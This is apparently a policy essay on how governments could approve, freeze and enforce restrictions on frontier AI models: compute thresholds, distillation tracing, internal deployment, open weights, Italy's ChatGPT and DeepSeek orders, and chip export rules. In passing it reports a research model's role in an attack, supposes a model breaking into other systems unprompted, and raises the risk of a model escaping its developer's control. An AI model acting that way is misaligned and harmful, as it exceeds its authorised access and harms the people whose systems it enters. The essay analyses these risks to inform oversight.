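Belfield expected the notices to become stricter in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval to start. He compared this approval to what regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator was not assured that the risks were low enough, the run would not go ahead. Governments could enforce the rule by denying non-compliant companies the large numbers of advanced chips that a frontier run needs. He thought the extra burden would be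 small, because companies already plan and check such expensive runs carefully.

The main objection is that nobody can judge a model that does not yet exist. Belfield concedes that people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released, so he uses computing power as a proxy for risk. The Hugging Face incident shows how rough that measure is. The research model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, so computing power alone would not have singled it out. But OpenAI knew before the run began that it would train the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. An application that described those aims would have given a regulator better grounds for questions than the size of the run.

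Smaller runs can also provide some evidence in advance, as OpenAI's did in August, although a larger model may behave differently. A regulator would have a sounder basis for the first approval if it relied on things it can inspect before training starts, such as the security of the weights, the barriers between the model and the internet, and a test of whether staff can stop the run promptly. On weight security, Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The regulator could leave questions about capability to the hold points, when there would be a model to test.

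## Which models and copies a freeze covers

Unlike a nuclear reactor, a model can be copied within minutes, altered and built into other products. The drafters of a freeze therefore have to specify which developers it binds, which versions count as the frozen model and which uses must stop. If they define these poorly, a renamed copy could stay on sale while a hospital loses the tool that summarises its patients' notes.

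### Which developers and models are in scope

Most laws on frontier AI identify models by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives several reasons for using this measure. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, officials can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, or count its users before it goes on sale.

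*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would prohibit training above a specified amount of computation, but their limits run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range.

Any fixed threshold will also go out of date, as an example with invented rates illustrates. Suppose that when lawmakers set a threshold of 10²⁶, no model below it can help an amateur make a pathogen. Better methods then cut the computing needed for that capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers do half of the training by reinforcement learning. They also let the model work longer on each answer, which replaces nine-tenths of the training.

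| Stage | Total training operations needed for the same capability | Pre-training operations only |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers draw the line | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Two years of better methods | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Half of the training moves to reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Longer work on each answer replaces nine-tenths of the training | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²³ |

The last model is as dangerous as the first, but its training compute is only 1/90 of the threshold, or 1/180 if the law counts only pre-training. The FRONTIER Act avoids the larger shortfall by also counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU's Act nor the revoked American order counts the compute spent on using a model. The paper's own example, also hypothetical, cuts training compute a hundredfold,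 from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that running models already took about four times as much compute as training them, though some of that presumably just serves more customers.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only while the models below it stay harmless and dangerous ones need large clusters of chips that officials can monitor. Developers could avoid this monitoring by spreading a training run across many small sites. A fixed threshold also covers more harmless models as chips get cheaper. The FRONTIER Act lets officials correct only this last problem, since they may raise its threshold but never lower it.

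The EU's threshold is less rigid. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computing an imperfect proxy for capability. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model can't match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it may then consider test results and the model's reach, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

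Another option is a threshold that moves as the field advances. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition wouldn't need updating, but a model that can help make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when the definition no longer covers it.

Financial thresholds are a poorer measure of danger. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. If the price of computing halved, developers could buy twice as much training for $100 million, and a more capable model would be exempt. Bommasani and colleagues warn that thresholds based on a company's size can miss small developers of influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI.

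The FRONTIER Act uses revenue mainly to identify developers that can afford an audit. A developer must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill's halting power also covers developers with less money.

Pistillo and colleagues would use computing as a first filter, and Bommasani and colleagues would do the same if lawmakers use it at all. That seems right for a freeze. The amount of computing can determine who must report and run tests, but the regulator should be able to halt any model that the tests or an incident show to be dangerous, even if it falls below the computing threshold.

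### When an altered copy is still the same model

Anyone with a model's weights can make a derived model by changing them. Someone without the weights can still train a new model on the original's answers, a method called distillation.

The EU's guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could therefore use 10²⁴ operations to strip the safeguards from a model trained with 10²⁶, which is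 about 3 percent of the one-third threshold.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as an indicator of a significant change in a model's capabilities or risk, so the Commission might still act on a smaller modification. The rule is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork, but it would be poorly suited to defining what a freeze covers.

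Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order covers any version made by altering the frozen model's weights, however small the change, unless the order provides otherwise. The bill lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely), pruning (removing some of them) and merging with another model. An order also covers any model developed after the order is issued and trained "in substantial part" on the frozen model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

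Under the bill, a freeze on a model also covers modified versions of it. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce freezes a model called Heron because it helps amateurs make a pathogen. Heron's developer then compresses it to half its size, fine-tunes it to sound friendlier and sells it as Heron Lite. The order covers Heron Lite immediately, and officials need not show that it is as dangerous as Heron. This keeps the developer from evading the freeze by altering the model, but the freeze would also cover a repaired Heron. The Secretary can avoid that by forbidding the developer to offer Heron without a particular safeguard, because the bill lets an order depend on which safeguards are present.

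The same developer then trains a new model, Kestrel, partly on Heron's answers. The bill does not define "substantial part". Officials should consider whether Heron's answers taught Kestrel the ability that caused the freeze, rather than how much of the training text Heron wrote. If they went by the share of text, they would freeze a harmless Kestrel if Heron had written 40 percent of it by tidying up web pages about cookery, but leave a dangerous Kestrel on sale if Heron had written only 2 percent, all of it worked examples in virology. If the developer had finished Kestrel a week before the order, the clause on outputs would not apply, and the Secretary would have to name Kestrel separately.

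Plover, from an unrelated company, is the hardest case. It makes the same odd mistakes as Heron, and officials suspect the company trained it on millions of Heron's answers. The company denies this and won't show its training data.

Researchers have had some success in identifying models built from another model's weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared the outputs of more than 600 small models. They identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models they flagged were in fact derived. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the fact that a model memorizes text from late in its training best. They tested whether the pattern of memorization in a suspected derivative matched the original's training order. For all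 but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, they found very strong statistical evidence that the model was derived from the original.

Plover has its own weights, so officials would need a test for distillation, and that research is at an earlier stage. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) adapts methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a particular text. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small models on another model's reasoning and others without it, then measured which group a suspect model resembled. Their preliminary test, on one original model, caught every distilled copy with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. At that rate, if officials tested one copy and 50 other models, they would expect to flag the copy and one of the others, so only about half of their accusations would be right. The company might also alter Plover to defeat the test. *Stemma*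 (2026), another method of tracing a model's origin, assumes that nobody has done this, which is risky when a company faces a freeze.

Even proof that Plover learned from Heron might not bring Plover under the freeze. The order binds Heron's developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but a rival that copied Heron against its developer's wishes is none of these. The Secretary would need a separate order against Plover, and could issue one only if Plover's training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Distillation is attractive because it takes far fewer. Officials would do better to test Plover for the dangerous ability, however Plover acquired it, but Congress would first have to let them act on models below the threshold.

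### Which uses have to stop

An order under the FRONTIER Act can be limited to particular people or uses. The lightest order would end public access but let selected customers keep using the model, as Anthropic's approved organisations did with Mythos 5 in late June. That keeps anonymous users away from the model, but each approved customer adds people who could misuse it. A ban on all customers need not delay repairs, because the bill's definition of deployment excludes access that a developer gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

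Neither order would stop the developer's own staff from using the model, and they may have the least restricted version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Some internal systems can also read private code or start training runs. If officials fear that a model will escape its developer's control, stopping only sales could leave the greatest danger in place.

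Existing laws are vague about internal use. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, would ban a developer that broke its rules from releasing a model to outsiders, but not from using it internally.

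The European Commission holds that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. Kwon and Casper go further and argue that a company that uses a model to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for the scientific research exemption. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the whole matter as unresolved.

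A freeze should normally let the developer study and repair the model, but an exemption for "research" would be easy to abuse. A company can experiment on a model and use it to write software on the same day. Kwon and Casper point out that a company may come to rely on an experimental model gradually, with no clear moment of deployment.

An order could instead list what the model may access or do. It might let named staff run the model on isolated machines, where it can't reach the internet, change the company's code, or start training runs. An inspector can check those permissions much more easily than the purpose of each experiment.

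### Why nobody can recall published weights

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without an internet connection or further contact with the developer. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 percent of them obey a recall, the other 1,000 still have copies that work as well as the original, and they can make as many more as they like.

An order can still forbid the developer to publish later versions, and require hosting platforms to delete the files and cloud companies to stop selling access. Firms that use the model in their products will mostly comply because they have customers and reputations to lose. The largest models need more chips than most people own, so cloud companies could also prevent some people who downloaded a copy from running it.

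Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that companies already sell the underlying technology for 15 of them. But the methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, though a platform's own controls may survive. A recall of open weights would therefore mostly affect people who were unlikely to misuse the model. It would still make casual misuse harder, but a capable attacker with enough chips could ignore it.

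Under the FRONTIER Act, an order binds a hosting platform only if the platform knows of the order and acts with the developer. That probably covers a site that publishes a model's weights at the developer's request, but not a stranger who uploads them again elsewhere. Congress could fix this weakness by giving hosts a duty of their own. The EU already applies its systemic-risk duties to open models, so the Commission could at least request a recall.

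The regulator has far more power before a model's weights are published. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a change that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A stricter law could require a conditional permit for publication and make the developer first offer the model online for several months, while it can still switch the model off. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, and they could fairly object if an equally capable model was already free to download.

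### How wide to draw the order

Suppose Heron answers 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them seek help with a weapon. A freeze on the whole service stops those 100 requests along with 9,999,900 harmless ones. If the order instead requires a filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, the filter lets five dangerous requests through each day and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. The narrower order is better if a dangerous answer can do only limited damage, but not if one of the five answers that get through each day could start an epidemic.

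Narrow orders also fail to cover substitutes. If Heron's developer made a sister model from the same base model, an order that named only Heron would not cover the sister, because neither is a modified version of the other. The Secretary could name the base model, but the order would then cover every version of it, including harmless ones. Customers could also move to a rival's model with the same fault, and the Secretary would need another order to freeze that model.

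An order's practical effect also depends on which users the developer can tell apart. The June order against foreign nationals cut off all of Anthropic's customers because the company could not tell which of them were foreign nationals. A conditional permit could require developers to build controls in advance that would let a later order block only one group of users or one kind of request.

A broad order may do the most harm to people who had nothing to do with the danger. A hospital that buys software for summarising patients' notes may not know that the software runs on Heron. A firm could lose its customer service overnight. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a day with Heron's help and 400 without it. Over a 99-day suspension, or about 70 working days, it would build a backlog of 600 × 70 = 42,000 claims.

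Whether such users can safely have an exemption depends on what is wrong with the model. If Heron is dangerous because amateurs ask it about pathogens, a hospital that uses it only for patients' notes could keep using it. But a hospital is one of the worst places to leave Heron running if the model breaks into other computer systems without being instructed to.

The FRONTIER Act requires every emergency order to include a timeline for compliance and lets the Secretary exempt categories of users. It does not require the Secretary to consider people who depend on the model. Other regulators have accommodated those affected by a restriction, as the Federal Reserve did for small firms during the pandemic and the FDA can for patients in a halted trial. An AI regulator could similarly give hospitals 30 days to switch models, though a long grace period would make it harder to argue that the danger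 was imminent.

Users would need less time if they already had a replacement. A law could require suppliers of hospital or government software to test a fallback model beforehand, like the one Anthropic uses for Fable 5's blocked requests. This would cost money, since a model may need months of adjustment before it summarises medical notes well. A fallback based on an earlier Heron model would be cheaper to test, but it might have the same fault and fall under the same order.

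## Enforcement across borders

An American freeze on Heron would bind its developer, but if Plover's developer is based abroad, the Secretary of Commerce may have nobody to serve with an order. Suppose Plover's developer is headquartered in China, rents a data centre in Malaysia, sells to customers in Italy and trains on chips designed in California. Each of the four countries can regulate a different part of its business.

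| Country's role | Whom it can compel | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the developer | The company, its managers and its staff, wherever they do the work | Foreign rivals, and copies that other people have downloaded |
| Host of the data centre | The operator, who can switch off the chips | The developer's staff, and copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Market for the model | The developer, if it wants to keep selling there, and local firms such as app stores and business customers | Training, sales in other countries, and users who get around a block |
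| Source of the chips | Chip makers and exporters, and data centres that will need more chips | Chips made elsewhere, most chips already delivered, and published weights |

A developer's home country has the most power over it. In June 2026, a letter about foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within hours. A developer could move its headquarters to escape such orders, but when American manufacturers in Hanna's study faced clean-air rules, they shifted abroad only modestly.

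The host country can stop a training run by having the operator cut the power, but the developer can continue the run wherever it finds enough chips. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, fill 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transmit in 27 minutes. Finding tens of thousands of free chips for a frontier run could take months, so the order would delay a frontier run far longer than a small one.

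A country that is only a market depends on how much the developer wants its customers. Italy has tested this twice, with opposite results.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union at the time. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, since disobeying the order could have led to a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

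The order contained no release condition, but the Garante published a list on 12 April. By the end of that month, OpenAI had to:

- explain publicly how it used people's data;
- stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and rely on their consent or its own legitimate interest instead;
- let people object to that use, and have false statements about them corrected or deleted, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
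- ask Italian users to confirm their age before they returned.

On 28 April, four weeks after the block began, the Garante let ChatGPT return. OpenAI had until mid-May to start a public information campaign and until the end of September to install a system that would keep out children under 13. Anthropic never received a comparable list of conditions from Lutnick. But the Garante's conditions were much easier to write than conditions about dangerous capabilities would be, because anyone can see whether a website has a privacy notice.

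In January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and by then the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so an Italian company could still download R1 and run it on its own computers.

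That gap mattered little for privacy, since a company running R1 on its own machines sends no data to China. It would defeat a safety freeze, because a model that helps people make weapons does so wherever it runs. The two cases also suggest that the threat of losing market access works mainly on companies that want to do business in that market. OpenAI was building a business in Europe and changed its service within a month, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied.

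### What the ban did to Italian programmers

The 2023 order is one of the few AI suspensions whose effects economists have measured. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. It compares Italians with Austrians and French people before and after the ban, assuming that all three groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way. In the first two business days, Italians with a listed employer were about 50 percent less likely to publish a new version of their software. Over the next three business days, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

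On an average day, only about 24 in every 1,000 of these developers published a new version, and the ban cut that by about 12. Kreitmeir and Raschky summarise this as a 50 percent fall in output. That overstates their findings, because broader measures, such as the number of contributions to shared code, showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for developers without a listed employer. Separately, *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week. The safest reading of the two results is that the loss was small and brief.

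Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose significantly in Italy after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers may have lost output because they spent time getting around the block. If so, the quick recovery suggests that people soon went back to using ChatGPT, which is bad news for a regulator. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper from the same project, points out that many employers forbid bypass tools on work devices, so a block probably holds better in offices than at home. The paper treats its estimates as a lower bound on the harm because some users evaded the ban.

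These figures are a poor guide to how disruptive a longer suspension would be now. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and few firms had built it into their work. A hospital or bank that has spent years adapting its software to one model could not recover in three days.

### The fine that did not survive

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It alleged that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis, had failed to report the data breach, and had not set up age verification or run the information campaign ordered in 2023. The deadlines for those last two measures fell after ChatGPT's return. A regulator that lifts a freeze before the developer has met every condition needs a later penalty to enforce the rest, and in this case the penalty failed.

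The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains the reasoning. Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a company that operates across the Union answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main base. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before the recognition. The court held that every undecided case should have moved to Ireland, where the allegations will presumably be examined next.

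The judgment concerned the fine and does not rule out another emergency order. Under the GDPR, a national authority can take urgent measures for up to three months, even against a company based elsewhere in the EU. An authority could therefore freeze a service quickly but have no power to punish the company for ignoring the conditions on which the freeze was lifted.

ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, advises AI companies that the choice of where to settle in Europe is "a strategic lever for risk management". A company can use this choice to influence who judges it, even after an investigation has begun. The EU's AI Act removes this problem for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can enforce the rules for them.

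### How much of a freeze leaks away

Leakage is the share of activity stopped in one place that reappears in another. If a freeze stops 100 training runs at home and 40 reappear abroad, leakage is 40 percent and the net cut is 60 runs. Activity could also be measured in computing hours or requests to a model.

A freeze can reduce activity by more than it reduces risk. Suppose that 40 of 100 units of frozen work move abroad. If weaker rules make that work twice as dangerous there, it carries as much risk as 80 units did at home, and the freeze removes only 20 percent of the original risk. If the work is two and a half times as dangerous (40 × 2.5 = 100), the freeze does not reduce risk at all. Nobody has measured how much activity moves abroad under an AI freeze. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that people looked for ways around Italy's ChatGPT ban, but did not establish how much of their use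 continued.

Activity can also reappear later, when competitors catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. If only the developers of closed models obeyed a six-month pause today, and open models kept improving at the same pace, open models would be about two months ahead when it ended. Even the FRONTIER Act's time limits could use up the lead, because a full 45-day provisional order followed by one 90-day final order lasts 135 days, or about four and a half months.

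This calculation probably overstates the loss from most freezes. An order against one company leaves its domestic rivals free to continue, so the country could keep its lead. A company barred only from releasing a model can keep improving it internally. Developers of open models also learn from closed ones, partly by training on their answers, so they would have less to learn from if the leading companies released nothing.

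The short lag weakens the safety case for a one-sided freeze too. If an open model gains the same dangerous ability four months later, the freeze delays the danger by four months. That could be enough time to repair a known flaw in hospital software, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. A regulator planning a longer freeze would need a way to enforce it on the open developers.

Supporters of a freeze can reply that evasion is expensive at the frontier. A developer that leaves a large market loses its customers there and still has to find chips, electricity and specialised staff elsewhere. There are also few frontier developers, and Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has six to 59 manufacturers.

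That is a good reply for new frontier training. It is much weaker for an ability that frontier models had a year ago, because a smaller company can reproduce it with fewer chips. It also does little to deter a developer like DeepSeek, whose home market is in a country that has not joined the freeze.

### Withholding chips

The United States already uses access to chips to pressure foreign developers, though for national security reasons, not because they have failed a safety test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added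 around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries.

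The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them would need over ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations:

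10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds

The limit is therefore far below what a frontier run needs. Spreading one run over several sites would not avoid the limit, because the rule adds together data centres that share their work.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre needs permission before it starts renting out this much capacity to a restricted company, and one that already does so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on a restricted company's behalf. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

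The Commerce Department can restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, to make their governments cooperate. It also now requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, the kind of records a regulator would need to find an unreported training run.

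A government could use the same licensing system to enforce a safety freeze, by refusing a licence to any data centre that hosts a developer under a freeze. At present the rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer needs a licensed data centre and a Canadian one does not, regardless of their safeguards.

The rule may also be open to much the same challenge as the June order against Anthropic, because BIS used to treat remote access as outside export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the bill to extend the controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. The November rule looks somewhat easier to defend because the chips are controlled goods, but it is not clear that a data centre that already owns its chips exports anything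 by taking on a new customer.

The same rule repealed a control on exporting model weights, which the Biden administration had adopted in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. The United States now has stricter rules for chips but no standing rule specifically for weights. A developer that sent a frozen model's weights abroad would need far fewer chips to run the model than it had needed to train it, possibly too few to exceed the limit.

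Withholding chips also takes effect slowly, except where a data centre loses permission to use the chips it has. A developer with a full data centre can go on training for years without buying more. China may eventually not need American chips, and every new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to build their own supply. Bessent said that they had ordered few H200s as they tried to do so, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

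### Enforcing one another's freezes

Countries could get round some of these limits through mutual recognition, under which each accepts the others' decisions as grounds for its own. If a developer's home regulator froze a model, partner countries would bar it from their markets and data centres without repeating the investigation. The developer would have fewer places to sell or run the model, so leakage would fall.

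After the grounding of the 737 MAX, China and the European Union each decided for themselves when to let the aircraft fly again. AI regulators could enforce a partner country's freeze immediately but, like these aviation authorities, check the fixes themselves before readmitting the model. A slow or cautious country would then delay the model only in its own market.

Partners would need a reason to trust the original decision. A European authority asked to enforce Lutnick's letter of June 2026 would have had no evidence to assess, and might have suspected that the order served American interests. A final order under the FRONTIER Act would at least contain written findings that a foreign regulator could review.

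Belfield proposes a treaty that would give countries a stronger incentive to regulate AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each country properly regulates its own frontier developers. The agency could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regulatory regime could not import advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would randomly audit chips to check that they were still where their owners said.

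Belfield's scheme could work well for countries that have to import their chips. But it gives the United States little reason to submit to inspection, because American companies design the chips that everyone else wants, and the scheme's leverage over China will weaken as Chinese chips improve. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. He also warns that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power or across scattered sites.

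### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a first step towards a shared threshold, because each government could at least understand what the other meant by a failure.

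Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI carry out major military actions without human involvement. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The American chip rule took effect the same day, despite objections from two Chinese ministries.

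The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country. So far, only state law in the United States requires such reporting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries could manage.

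None of the announced agreements requires the United States or China to stop a model. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A trade truce was about to expire on 10 January, and the dispute over chips was unresolved. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers before the meeting, Beijing could use the new channel to ask Washington to shut it down. Washington would have to ask the company to do so voluntarily, or try to use export law again.
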